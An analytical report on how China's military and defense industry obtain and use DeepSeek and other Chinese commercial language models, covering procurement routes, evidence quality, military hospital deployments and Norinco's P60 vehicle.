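# Use of DeepSeek and other Chinese commercial AI models by China's military and defense industry

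## How a commercial AI model reaches a Chinese military user

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a language model that came close to the best American systems at reasoning, cost far less to use, and was free to download. Chinese military units soon began asking for DeepSeek by name. Since then, military hospitals, arms makers, command staffs, cyber units and laboratories have sought or installed its models and, less often, those of other commercial developers. Two US House committees collected procurement records that also list Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

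The Chinese military publishes some of what it wants to buy but very little about what it uses, so it is hard to establish what it gets from these companies. The question also matters to the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. People in Washington disagree about whether limits on China's civilian AI companies also hold back its armed forces.

### The military and its suppliers

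The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. Besides combat units, it runs hospitals, universities and research institutes, which also buy AI. It gets most of its weapons from a few large state-owned groups. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars and command systems, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) makes missiles and drones, Norinco makes weapons for land forces, and AVIC makes aircraft. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven public universities with close ties to these groups, work with the PLA on research.

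Chinese leaders have tried for decades to join the defense industry to the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the effort to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defense program. Under Xi, the policy is mainly meant to use civilian companies, universities and technology to strengthen the military, partly by having them compete for contracts that once went automatically to state groups. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, though its aims seem unchanged.

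The policy serves a practical need. The PLA wants "intelligentized" forces, which use AI to sort information and speed up decisions. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the state conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technology this requires, so the PLA increasingly turns to commercial firms. Both studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

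The US introduced its chip export controls in October 2022 and has revised them several times. *Two Loops*, Luong's 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that the controls mainly target the advanced chips companies use to train the most capable models. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a path for licensed sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200 (McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). The US Commerce Department has confirmed in guidance that the 2023 rules still bind companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries abroad (Billman, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

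### Training, inference and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. To train a model, the developer feeds trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through thousands of chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Inference is running the finished model to respond to people's questions.

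By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use, and inference takes about two. Inference therefore uses as much computing as training only once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model, at 36 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its users would have to run about 108 trillion tokens through it, or roughly a hundred billion exchanges of a thousand tokens each, to match the computing Alibaba used to train it. A consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach that volume, but a hospital or a command staff will not come near it. A military unit that adopts a finished model therefore benefits from the training run and needs computing only for its own queries.

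The developer decides whether a military user can get its own copy of a model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Luong found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and by March 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. The developers usually keep their training data private, which makes it hard for outsiders to rebuild such a model from scratch, but outsiders can still modify it as they like.

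Local deployment means running the model on one's own servers. Open weights allow this, and for a military user that is their decisive advantage, because the servers can be on a network with no internet connection, so questions and documents stay on site. A PLA request from May 2026 explicitly required that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models all work entirely on an internal military network, IANS reports.

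The hardware needed to run DeepSeek's R1 varies widely with the version. The full model has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up more memory than eight Nvidia H100 chips have. DeepSeek also released smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. The smallest runs on a laptop. A tender that specifies "DeepSeek" without a size could refer to any of these models, which differ widely in capability.

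### Three routes

The cheapest route is to download the model's files. A unit needs suitable servers and somebody who can set up the software. Once the developer has published the model, it has nothing more to do, gets no list of who runs the model and cannot take it back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in its joint report with the House's China committee that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. But a developer has little chance of catching a breach on a network it cannot see. The committee was concerned about American companies unknowingly adopting Chinese models, but the mechanism it describes applies equally to Chinese military units: someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products that do not disclose its origin.

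Downloading a model also has drawbacks. The model isn't updated after release or connected to the unit's own maps, records or sensors, and the unit gets no help when something breaks.

Contractors fill this gap. A contractor installs the open weights, which are free, on servers, connects them to the customer's data, adds an interface and sells the result as a product. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm from northern China, was among the largest winners. It has clearance to work on classified projects, and its servers rely mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. The defense contracts that Cheung and Lau describe for this firm, worth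 tens of millions of renminbi, are all for AI hardware.

When a contractor supplies the model, as with a download, DeepSeek need not sign anything, receive any money or know the end customer. The contractor does need the right clearances and a paying customer who will accept a modest product. Probasco and colleagues found that most PLA requests for AI in 2023 and 2024 had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Those terms suit a firm that builds on another company's model but would be too tight for one that had to train its own.

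In direct service, the developer's own engineers might install the model, tune it on military data, hand over a version that the public does not have, or run it for the customer on the company's machines. Closed models can reach a military user only in this way or through a reseller with the developer's permission. Direct service is the one route that requires the company to know what kind of customer it is serving and agree to it. A US official has alleged that DeepSeek provides direct service, and the House committees suspect a channel between Zhipu and a military cyber unit.

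Some military contractors have ties to commercial AI developers. iFlytek Digital, which sells speech and translation systems to the PLA, was a subsidiary of the AI developer iFlytek until 2021. McFaul and colleagues cite reports that iFlytek then sold its shares to new owners who included iFlytek's own executives. The developer's leadership may therefore still have a stake in iFlytek Digital, even though it is formally a separate contractor.

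A purchasing notice that requires a system to run DeepSeek on a closed network is equally consistent with a download by the unit's own staff, a contractor's product, or a visit from DeepSeek's engineers. Claiming that the company itself is involved therefore requires evidence other than the model's name in a purchasing document.

### Who was already selling AI to the PLA

The contractor route existed before DeepSeek did. The best measure of it is the CSET study by McFaul and colleagues, which covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually the price. To decide which notices concerned AI, the researchers sorted them once by keyword and once with an OpenAI model, and a person settled any disagreements. They counted contracts won by subsidiaries under the parent organization.

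By this count, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. The study looks closely only at those 338, of which 243 (72 percent) were companies that declare no state ownership, which CSET calls "nontraditional vendors". This label is based on the firms' own statements, and the researchers think many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

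Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a value. These totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is enough to buy a piece of software, a simulator or a few drones. The sums are small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year.

State-owned enterprises and research institutions with defense ties still led the ranking, taking eleven of the top fifteen places. CETC won 90 contracts, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the Seven Sons won 114 between them. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. As a group, nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but they received $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned enterprises, whose average contract was more than four times as large. Among repeat winners, state-owned enterprises received more than 60 percent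 of the disclosed value.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent, which suggests real competition in a sector where private firms used to have little chance. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so a small firm that came in fifth isn't counted.

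The data provide only limited evidence about commercial language models. They exclude secret contracts, which the researchers could not see, and medical projects, so military hospitals are missing. The study's definition of AI includes drones, virtual-reality trainers and data labeling as well as language models. The data also end in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The study does establish that the PLA was already buying AI from hundreds of small private firms when R1 appeared. Any of those firms could then build on a strong model for free.

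Cheung and Lau later found that private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, which is consistent with this. They also infer from the high-value orders to 100 Trust that traditional suppliers cannot meet the military's demand. Orders to one firm are weak evidence for that, because much of the money in the CSET data still went to traditional suppliers.

### Grades of evidence

A claim that the PLA "uses" a particular model may be based on anything from a conference paper to a photograph. Research papers and patents are the weakest evidence, followed in increasing strength by tenders, award notices, demonstrations, announced deployments and observed use.

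A research paper shows that researchers considered a use or tried it in a laboratory. A patent application seeks to protect an idea that may never have been built. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an article that the Taipei Times carried in October 2025, but said it could not establish whether all the products existed. Papers can also be wrong about the model itself. Cheung and Lau summarize work from the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy and other institutes. In their summary, R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms, and the "more compact" V3 suits them better, though it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two have the same number of parameters. Whether the mistake comes from the original work or the summary, the claim is poor evidence that anyone has put either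 model on a drone.

A tender, or published request for bids, is good evidence of what a unit wanted on a given date, sometimes including the name of the model, but it does not show what happened afterward. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in a pack and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether any were delivered. Probasco and colleagues read a large part of a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They judged many to be experiments and found none for a major weapons system. Outsiders cannot easily check such work because the PLA's requests are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive.

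An award notice is stronger evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier won a contract, but it does not show that the supplier delivered or that the product works. For the same two years, CSET counted over 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards. These figures do not show what share of requests led to contracts, because the researchers built the two collections separately, the awards exclude medical projects and have a gap in early 2023, and some awards may never have appeared on a public website.

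In a demonstration, a manufacturer or military unit shows a working product under conditions it chooses, such as at an arms fair or in a state television report. This proves that the product exists, but seldom reveals how much of its performance comes from the language model and how much from older software.

In an announced deployment, an institution says it has a model in service. In May 2025, for example, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute said his team was using DeepSeek. Such statements are direct and often true, but they come from people with a reason to look modern, and "using" may mean only that a few staff members draft documents with the model.

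Observed use, the highest grade, requires a witness independent of both buyer and seller. Such witnesses exist for hardware. According to McFaul and colleagues, the private company Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001 drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Outsiders cannot photograph a language model running on a closed server. The House committees had classified briefings as well as procurement records to draw on, but they did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, according to IANS.

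### How often the PLA asks for DeepSeek

Three figures for DeepSeek's presence in Chinese military procurement circulated in 2025, and they differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Who counted | Figure | What it covers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US State Department official, June 2025 (Reuters, in the Taipei Times (2025)) | More than 150 references | Procurement records of the PLA and of other entities with ties to the defense industry | Reuters could not verify the data |
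| Cheung and Lau, October 2025 | "Dozens" of documents | Notices on a PLA procurement platform over six months that explicitly call for DeepSeek-based tools | Reuters could not verify all the tenders |
| Reuters, October 2025 (in the Taipei Times) | A dozen tenders | Tenders by PLA entities in 2025 that its reporters had seen | Reporters saw the documents themselves |

The largest number is also the oldest, so growth over time cannot explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each party counted. The official spoke of references, and a single project can produce several, such as a request, a correction and an award notice that each name DeepSeek. The official also included the defense industry, which adds state arms groups and perhaps their contractors to the PLA. Cheung and Lau counted distinct documents on one platform. Reuters counted only the tenders it had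 in hand, so its dozen is the firmest of the three figures but almost certainly an undercount.

Even the larger counts are a tiny share of all the notices posted. The platform that Cheung and Lau searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means fifty, about one notice in 90,000 mentioned DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that military AI accounts for a small part of the notices but still consider the concentration on one company significant. Reuters found a dozen tenders for DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, which offers some support for their view. DeepSeek's lead may have narrowed since then, as several of the 2026 notices in the House committees' report name Qwen alongside DeepSeek, in one case as an alternative.

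The three figures don't measure how many systems are in service. They can be too high for that purpose, because a tender for DeepSeek may end without a contract. They can also be too low, because a search for "DeepSeek" will find nothing if a unit asks for a "large model" and leaves the choice to the bidder, or if a contractor delivers DeepSeek under its own product name.

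## Military hospitals and other support services

In March 2025 the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theater Command, the regional command that defends Beijing, announced that it had authorized an "embedded deployment" of DeepSeek's R1-70B model. The model would suggest treatment plans to doctors, and all data would stay on local servers. DeepSeek had published R1 less than three months before. The hospital's announcement is the earliest well-documented case of a Chinese military institution using the company's models.

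This case is only relatively well documented. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the announcement on March 23, and other outlets repeated it, including The Independent in *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* and Daily Excelsior in *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions*. These reports share a source, so their agreement confirms nothing, and some details changed as the story was repeated. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says that military hospitals use DeepSeek to "produce data storage plans", which is almost certainly a garbled version of the hospital's remark about where it stores data.

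The central claim is still credible, because it comes from the hospital and describes something that dozens of other Chinese hospitals were doing that month. It counts as an announced deployment. The hospital said it had authorized the system, but that doesn't show how many doctors used it. "Embedded" probably means that the model works inside the software doctors already use for their notes. In such a setup, the software sends the patient's symptoms and test results to the model, the model returns a suggested plan as text, and the doctor accepts, edits or ignores it.

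The second case is the PLA General Hospital in Beijing, better known as the 301 Hospital, which treats senior officials as well as soldiers. Times of AI's *China’s PLA Adopts DeepSeek AI for Strategic Military Support*, which relays the Hong Kong report, lists it among the hospitals that have deployed DeepSeek. The Independent, citing the state newspaper Global Times, writes that "the military general hospital in Beijing", presumably the same institution, added DeepSeek to its electronic inpatient records to support diagnosis and treatment. The Independent gives neither the model version nor the hardware, so this case is less detailed than the first.

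### An American model under a Chinese name

Unless the hospital used an unofficial variant, its "R1-70B" is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Llama is a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. CTyun, the cloud service of the state carrier China Telecom, lists six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from the full R1, and only one has 70 billion parameters. In CTyun's installation guide, that model's files are named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

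DeepSeek started from a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained. It then fine-tuned the model on text generated by R1, so that the smaller model would learn to work through problems step by step as R1 does. Most of the model's general knowledge, including much of its medical knowledge, probably comes from Meta's training.

A PLA hospital was therefore benefiting from American computing that chip export controls do not restrict, because Meta's chips never had to leave Meta's data centers. The House Homeland Security Committee was worried about the difficulty of tracing renamed Chinese models, but in this case an American model reached a Chinese military hospital under a Chinese company's name. Chinese military laboratories have also built on Llama.

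The hospital could have used a DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama and probably lost little. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter version on Qwen, and CTyun describes both that version and the 70-billion one as matching OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, on several abilities. When a Chinese military document says only "DeepSeek", readers cannot tell how large the model is or whether its foundations come from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta.

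### What it takes to run one

The hospital probably chose a smaller model because of memory limits. To answer at a usable speed, a model has to fit entirely in the AI chips' memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). CTyun's file listing shows a similar total of 137,809,304 blocks, or 141 GB at the usual 1,024 bytes per block. Engineers can also round each parameter to 4 bits, which cuts the total to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

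The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB of memory even at 8 bits each. The model uses only a fraction of them for each token, which reduces computation, but they must all stay loaded because the next token may require different ones.

Huawei's Ascend servers, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, commonly have eight chips with 64 GB each, or 512 GB in all. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on one chip at 4 bits and on three at 16 bits. *华为昇腾910b单机部署DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, a Chinese blog post (topk-li, 2025), describes installing it on a single eight-chip server, which leaves plenty of room for the working memory that each open conversation needs. The full R1 is too large for one such server. At 8 bits, it needs two of them or one larger machine with sixteen chips, according to the documentation for vLLM, a free program for running language models (vLLM's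 *DeepSeek-R1*). At 16 bits, CTyun specifies four eight-chip servers.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Ascend hardware (64 GB per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-70B | 4 | 35 GB | One chip |
| R1-70B | 16 | 140 GB | Three chips at least; one eight-chip server in topk-li's account |
| Full R1 | 8 | 671 GB | Two eight-chip servers, or one with sixteen chips |
| Full R1 | 16 | 1,342 GB | Four eight-chip servers |

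These are minimums for running the model. A hospital where hundreds of doctors send questions at once would need more chips to keep waiting times down. Still, a large hospital can buy this much equipment out of an ordinary technology budget, and moving from the distilled model to the full one takes one or two extra servers.

### Civilian hospitals did the same thing first

The best survey of DeepSeek in Chinese medicine covers the country's top 100 hospitals. Jiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the hospitals' websites and official accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, up to late June 2025. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first dates from February 10, and by March 10 there were already 37, in 33 hospitals. The Central Theater Command's hospital was joining a rush that civilian hospitals had begun.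 (The researchers do not report military hospitals separately, so a few may be among the 100.)

Its choices were also typical. Every civilian hospital that named a version had chosen R1. In 37 of the 58 cases, the hospital ran the model privately, and the other 21 disclosures did not cover this. The most common use was help with diagnosis (35 cases), followed by writing records (29), handling appointments (28) and recommending treatment (23).

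Only 21 of the 58 hospital disclosures, or 36 percent, clearly mentioned assessing the model before deployment. Thirteen gave results, five named risks, and none explained how the hospital had tested the model. Some hospitals may have run tests without disclosing them, but Jiang and colleagues doubt that most had time for thorough testing, because the hospitals installed R1 so soon after its release.

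The results that hospitals did publish seem too favorable. They claimed 85 to 95 percent accuracy for treatment recommendations, the task that the Central Theater Command's hospital had in mind. Published studies in which clinical experts graded DeepSeek's recommendations found 63.9 to 87 percent. The comparison is loose, since the studies were small (the median one used 21 cases) and none tested a model that a hospital had installed. But the hospitals had a motive to exaggerate. Jiang and colleagues describe competitive pressure, amplified by social media, to adopt DeepSeek quickly and avoid seeming behind.

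FDD contrasts the PLA's openness about using DeepSeek with the Chinese Communist Party's earlier attempts to censor reports that the PLA had used Ernie, a model from the search company Baidu, in non-combat settings. FDD takes the change as a sign that the Party now wants to advertise its progress in military AI. A simpler explanation for the military hospitals' announcements is that nearly every ambitious hospital in China was announcing its use of DeepSeek in the same weeks.

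Professional guidance came after hospitals had rushed to install DeepSeek. *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang et al., *Chinese Medical Ethics*, 2025, issue 5), a consensus among experts from nearly 30 medical and academic institutions, tells hospitals to examine their clinical needs, technical capacity and legal risks before installing DeepSeek and to monitor its performance afterward. It is not publicly known whether either military hospital did any of this.

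### The July 2 notice

In a purchasing notice dated July 2, the military asked for a locally run DeepSeek or Qwen model to help generate medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions, according to IANS's account of the House committees' report. IANS does not name the unit.

It does not give the year either. The medical notice is probably from 2026, but it could be from 2025. Earlier years are ruled out because the earliest record IANS mentions dates from October 2024. In an article published in November 2026, "July" would normally mean July 2026. But IANS also describes a July 10 request, again without a year, for a cyber training system capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick found both phrases in a notice from March 2025. The military may have reissued that request a few months later, in July 2025, or over a year later,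 in July 2026.

The wording "DeepSeek or Qwen" suggests a buyer who regards the two as interchangeable and depends on neither company.

Civilian hospitals were ordering nearly the same product. In November 2025 a hospital in Guangxi, in southern China, asked for a language-model platform that would question patients before they saw a doctor, write up their records and control the quality of those records, all on the hospital's own equipment (First Affiliated Hospital of Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine's *采购需求* (2025)). It wanted delivery within six months. A Fuzhou hospital's requirements from July 2026 (Fuzhou University Affiliated Provincial Hospital's *服务内容*) include at least 350 medical microphones, so that the system can draft records from speech. They also require all core computing to take place on the internal network and forbid raw patient data from leaving it.

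Chinese hospitals routinely require local deployment, so it is not a specifically military precaution. A military hospital has an additional reason to require it, because a foreign intelligence service could use its records to learn how healthy a unit is or which senior official is ill. But the technical requirement is the same one that the hospital in Fuzhou imposed to protect ordinary patients.

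Civilian prices give a rough idea of scale. Packages for outpatient paperwork cost about 500,000 to 3 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $420,000), and hospital-wide projects covering several tasks cost 3 to 8 million, according to *医疗大模型，频现超千万元订单* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Only five publicly recorded orders had passed 10 million yuan. In one of them, Tencent won a 14.8 million yuan contract in June 2025 to build a specialist model for an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The July 2 notice describes work from the cheaper end of this market. Huxiu found almost no servers in the largest orders, so buyers are paying mostly for software, adaptation and upkeep.

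China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that more hospitals are now developing their own language models, going beyond installing those made by others. China Daily is state-owned and has an incentive to present this as progress, but the orders in Huxiu's article, which include tools for continued training, support this account.

### Armed police and mobilization offices

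The Hong Kong report of March 2025 also named two users outside medicine. One was the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force responsible for internal security. This is the weakest claim in the group. The Independent mentions the force in a single sentence, without naming a unit or a task. Times of AI adds that some units used DeepSeek for physical training and psychological counseling. If so, the model might be writing exercise plans or talking to distressed recruits, but the press accounts do not specify which.

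The other was the network of national defense mobilization offices, which prepare civilian people, transport and supplies for war or disaster. The office in Nanjing, a city of more than nine million people in eastern China, released a manual on using DeepSeek. FDD says the manual covers emergency evacuation planning, and Notebookcheck, a technology news site, says it also covers defense education and resource assessment. The manual is evidence that the office wanted its staff to use the model, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to produce an evacuation plan.

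Of these uses, evacuation planning comes closest to being a military task, because moving civilians out of a city under attack is part of fighting a war. A plausible but wrong answer could also do real harm, for instance if the model invented the capacity of a bridge or shelter. A general model has no current figures for either unless someone supplies them.

Sam Bresnick, the CSET researcher, told the South China Morning Post that hospitals and training programs give the PLA a "controlled environment for experimentation", where it can work through technical problems before using the models in riskier areas. This is plausible, because a doctor can review the model's advice before acting on it, and the hospital can later compare that advice with what happened to the patient. But for the PLA to learn from this, someone has to record the errors and pass them on to units outside medicine, and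 no public document describes such an effort.

The timing also fits the idea poorly. IANS reports that the military asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network in October 2024, five months before the hospital's announcement. Bresnick and McFaul later described a notice from March 2025, the same month as the announcement, in which a unit in Anhui Province wanted DeepSeek for a cyber training system.

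## Norinco's P60 vehicle and the arms makers

In February 2025 Norinco, the state-owned maker of weapons for land forces, unveiled an uncrewed vehicle called the P60. It is the best-known example of DeepSeek in Chinese military hardware. According to the Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times, DeepSeek powers the vehicle, which can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 km/h. Combat support includes carrying ammunition, scouting ahead of troops and bringing back the wounded. Communist Party officials promoted the P60 as an early sign of how China would use DeepSeek to catch up with the United States.

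The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek's model has a smaller role in the P60 than driving it. Driving would give the model far more control than it has in the hospital systems, where a doctor can read a bad suggestion and ignore it, because nobody has time to review the steering of a vehicle moving at 50 km/h.

### Who linked the P60 to DeepSeek

According to Asia Times, Landship Information Technology, a self-driving technology supplier in Chongqing, announced on February 27, 2025 that it had deployed DeepSeek in a military vehicle it calls the Xingji P60. The company said the vehicle combined Landship's civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's "military-use" language models. DeepSeek has not published a military model, so "military-use" probably means a public model used for military purposes.

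Self-driving specialists from Tsinghua University founded Landship in 2012, and the same team set up a sister company, IDriverPlus, in 2015. In October 2024 IDriverPlus agreed to develop all-terrain rescue vehicles with a Norinco subsidiary in Harbin. The P60 therefore looks like another case of a contractor adding a free model to its own product, which it can do without DeepSeek's help.

Norinco showed the vehicle at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi from February 17 to 21, apparently under another name. Asia Times identified it from online footage as the CS/VP16B. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* describes the CS/VP16B as a light six-wheeled carrier with a range of 200 km, including 20 km on electric power alone. The article gives it as an example of a vehicle that could carry such a system but does not identify it as the P60. It also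 suggests that DeepSeek could sort images, detect obstacles and plan short routes on board, but this is the outlet's own inference.

Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions and is not known to have explained publicly what the model does. Reuters does not name the officials who promoted the vehicle. Some of the publicity may have been local, because the photograph in Asia Times came from the website of Liangjiang, a development zone in Chongqing, where Landship is based.

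The speed figure also has little support. Army Recognition attributes it to Norinco but relies on Reuters for its account, and Asia Times gives no speed. In any case, a vehicle's top speed depends on its chassis and driving software, so the P60 could reach 50 km/h without a language model.

Landship's own schedule raises a further doubt. In February 2025 the company published a white paper, *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书*, on military uses of DeepSeek. A circulating copy carries a download date of February 11, six days before the fair opened. According to its last pages, Landship planned to move R1 onto Huawei's vehicle computer in March, to demonstrate language understanding and decision support, with image understanding to follow in April. It planned to demonstrate off-road driving and a system that takes orders in ordinary language later in the year.

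The company said in late February that it had already deployed DeepSeek in a vehicle, although its first demonstrations on the vehicle computer were not due until March. Landship may have run ahead of schedule, or the P60 may have used a different computer or a radio link to a model on a server. "Deployed" may also have meant little more than a first installation.

There is stronger evidence that Norinco demonstrated a vehicle than that DeepSeek was in it. Landship, which had a product to sell, made the claim about DeepSeek. Neither Reuters nor Asia Times reports that the PLA has bought one of the vehicles.

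Another Norinco vehicle, the tracked VU-T10, is somewhat better documented. *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, Mandal's article for the defense publisher Janes, reports that Norinco posted footage of the vehicle firing a 30 mm cannon. Norinco did not publish the results. The VU-T10 comes with a remote control station mounted on a command vehicle.

### Planning a trip and turning the wheel

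A language model could still be useful in a vehicle like the P60. If an officer orders the vehicle to bring ammunition to a platoon by dark and avoid the ridge road, the model can turn that order into a destination, a deadline and a forbidden route. Ordinary navigation software then computes a path, and the driving software follows it using cameras and other sensors. If a bridge is out, the model can propose another plan or prompt the officer to choose between meeting the deadline and avoiding the ridge road.

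A delay of several seconds does little harm at this stage. Conventional software can also check the model's output before the vehicle moves, for example by rejecting a destination that is not on the map.

Steering, by contrast, requires a controller to measure where the vehicle is, compare that with the planned path and correct the wheels, typically tens of times a second. Every correction has to arrive on time. Landship's white paper gives targets of five times a second (5 hertz) for R1 and once a second (1 hertz) for Janus-Pro 7B, a small DeepSeek model that handles images. At the once-a-second rate, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 13.9 meters per cycle.

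| Process | Time between outputs | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Steering controller at 50 hertz (typical order of magnitude) | 0.02 seconds | 0.28 meters |
| Landship's target for R1, 5 hertz | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 meters |
| Landship's target for Janus-Pro 7B, 1 hertz | 1 second | 13.9 meters |
| Model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning at 20 tokens a second (illustration) | 25 seconds | 347 meters |

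Landship does not explain what "5 hertz" measures. Five complete answers a second would leave no time for the long written reasoning that distinguishes R1 from other models. If the figure means five tokens a second, a plan of 100 tokens would take 20 seconds. The "R1" must be one of the small distilled versions, since the full model needs two eight-chip Ascend servers.

Planning and driving can overlap. One of Landship's planned demonstrations combined "end-to-end" driving, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. In most designs of this kind, the fast network drives while the larger model provides slower guidance on unusual scenes. A DeepSeek model used for that guidance could influence where the vehicle goes without driving it directly.

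Chinese military buyers already order vehicles built from separate systems. In November 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) specified an uncrewed anti-drone vehicle in *基于猛士平台的无人车辆系统*, with separate systems for driving, radar, optical tracking, communications and command, and both onboard and remote emergency stops. A supplier could add a language model to the command system of such a vehicle without changing the driving system.

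A Chinese patent application for drone software makes a similar split. Its machine-translated title is *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster offshore burst prevention decision-making method*, where "burst prevention" is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese term for breaking through an enemy's defenses. In the proposed method, a language model drafts a long-term strategy using a military knowledge base. The system then simulates the attack under that strategy and determines the immediate tactics in a separate step.

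### Landship's white paper on targeting

In the Chinese text of its white paper, Landship writes that DeepSeek "can" find military facilities and troop movements in satellite images, follow disguised ships by radar, and divide fire among several targets according to threat, distance and the weapons available. These are hypothetical examples, and Landship gives no test, data set or accuracy figure to support them. Reuters went further than the text when it summarized the paper as a claim that Landship's technology, built on Huawei chips, can rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. Huawei's chips appear mainly in the plan for future work, although Landship said in its announcement, reported by Asia Times, that it had drafted the paper with Huawei's vehicle-computing unit.

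Several of the claims do not fit the models DeepSeek had released. Landship credits DeepSeek with combining text, images and speech, but V3 and R1 handle only text. It describes a model that keeps updating its parameters as battlefield data come in, although a downloaded model's parameters stay fixed until somebody trains it further. Landship also lists advanced encryption among DeepSeek's abilities, which is a task for dedicated cryptographic software.

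The company is more careful in its chapter on problems, where it warns that commanders may not trust decisions they cannot explain, that jamming and bad weather could make the system fail, and that responsibility for accidental deaths is unsettled. The paper ends with an invitation to partners and a sales contact. It is good evidence of what one supplier to Norinco hoped to build, but weaker evidence of military use than a tender, which at least comes from a buyer.

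### Fighter designers and drone swarms

The Shenyang case is an announced deployment with a more credible source, a senior designer speaking on the record about his own team. Cheung and Lau report that the engineer, who heads the science and technology committee of AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute and worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in May 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. He praised the model's potential to offer new methods for aeronautical research.

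This deployment is in an office, however. Aircraft designers could use a language model to search technical papers, write analysis code or draft reports, as engineers in civilian firms do. Cheung and Lau do not give the model version, the network it ran on or the tasks it performed. Nothing in their account suggests that DeepSeek is on board a fighter or has changed the design of one.

According to Reuters, Beihang University in Beijing, one of the Seven Sons, is using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, the military term for light aircraft and small drones. The evidence is a 2025 patent filing, which does not show that anyone built or flew the system.

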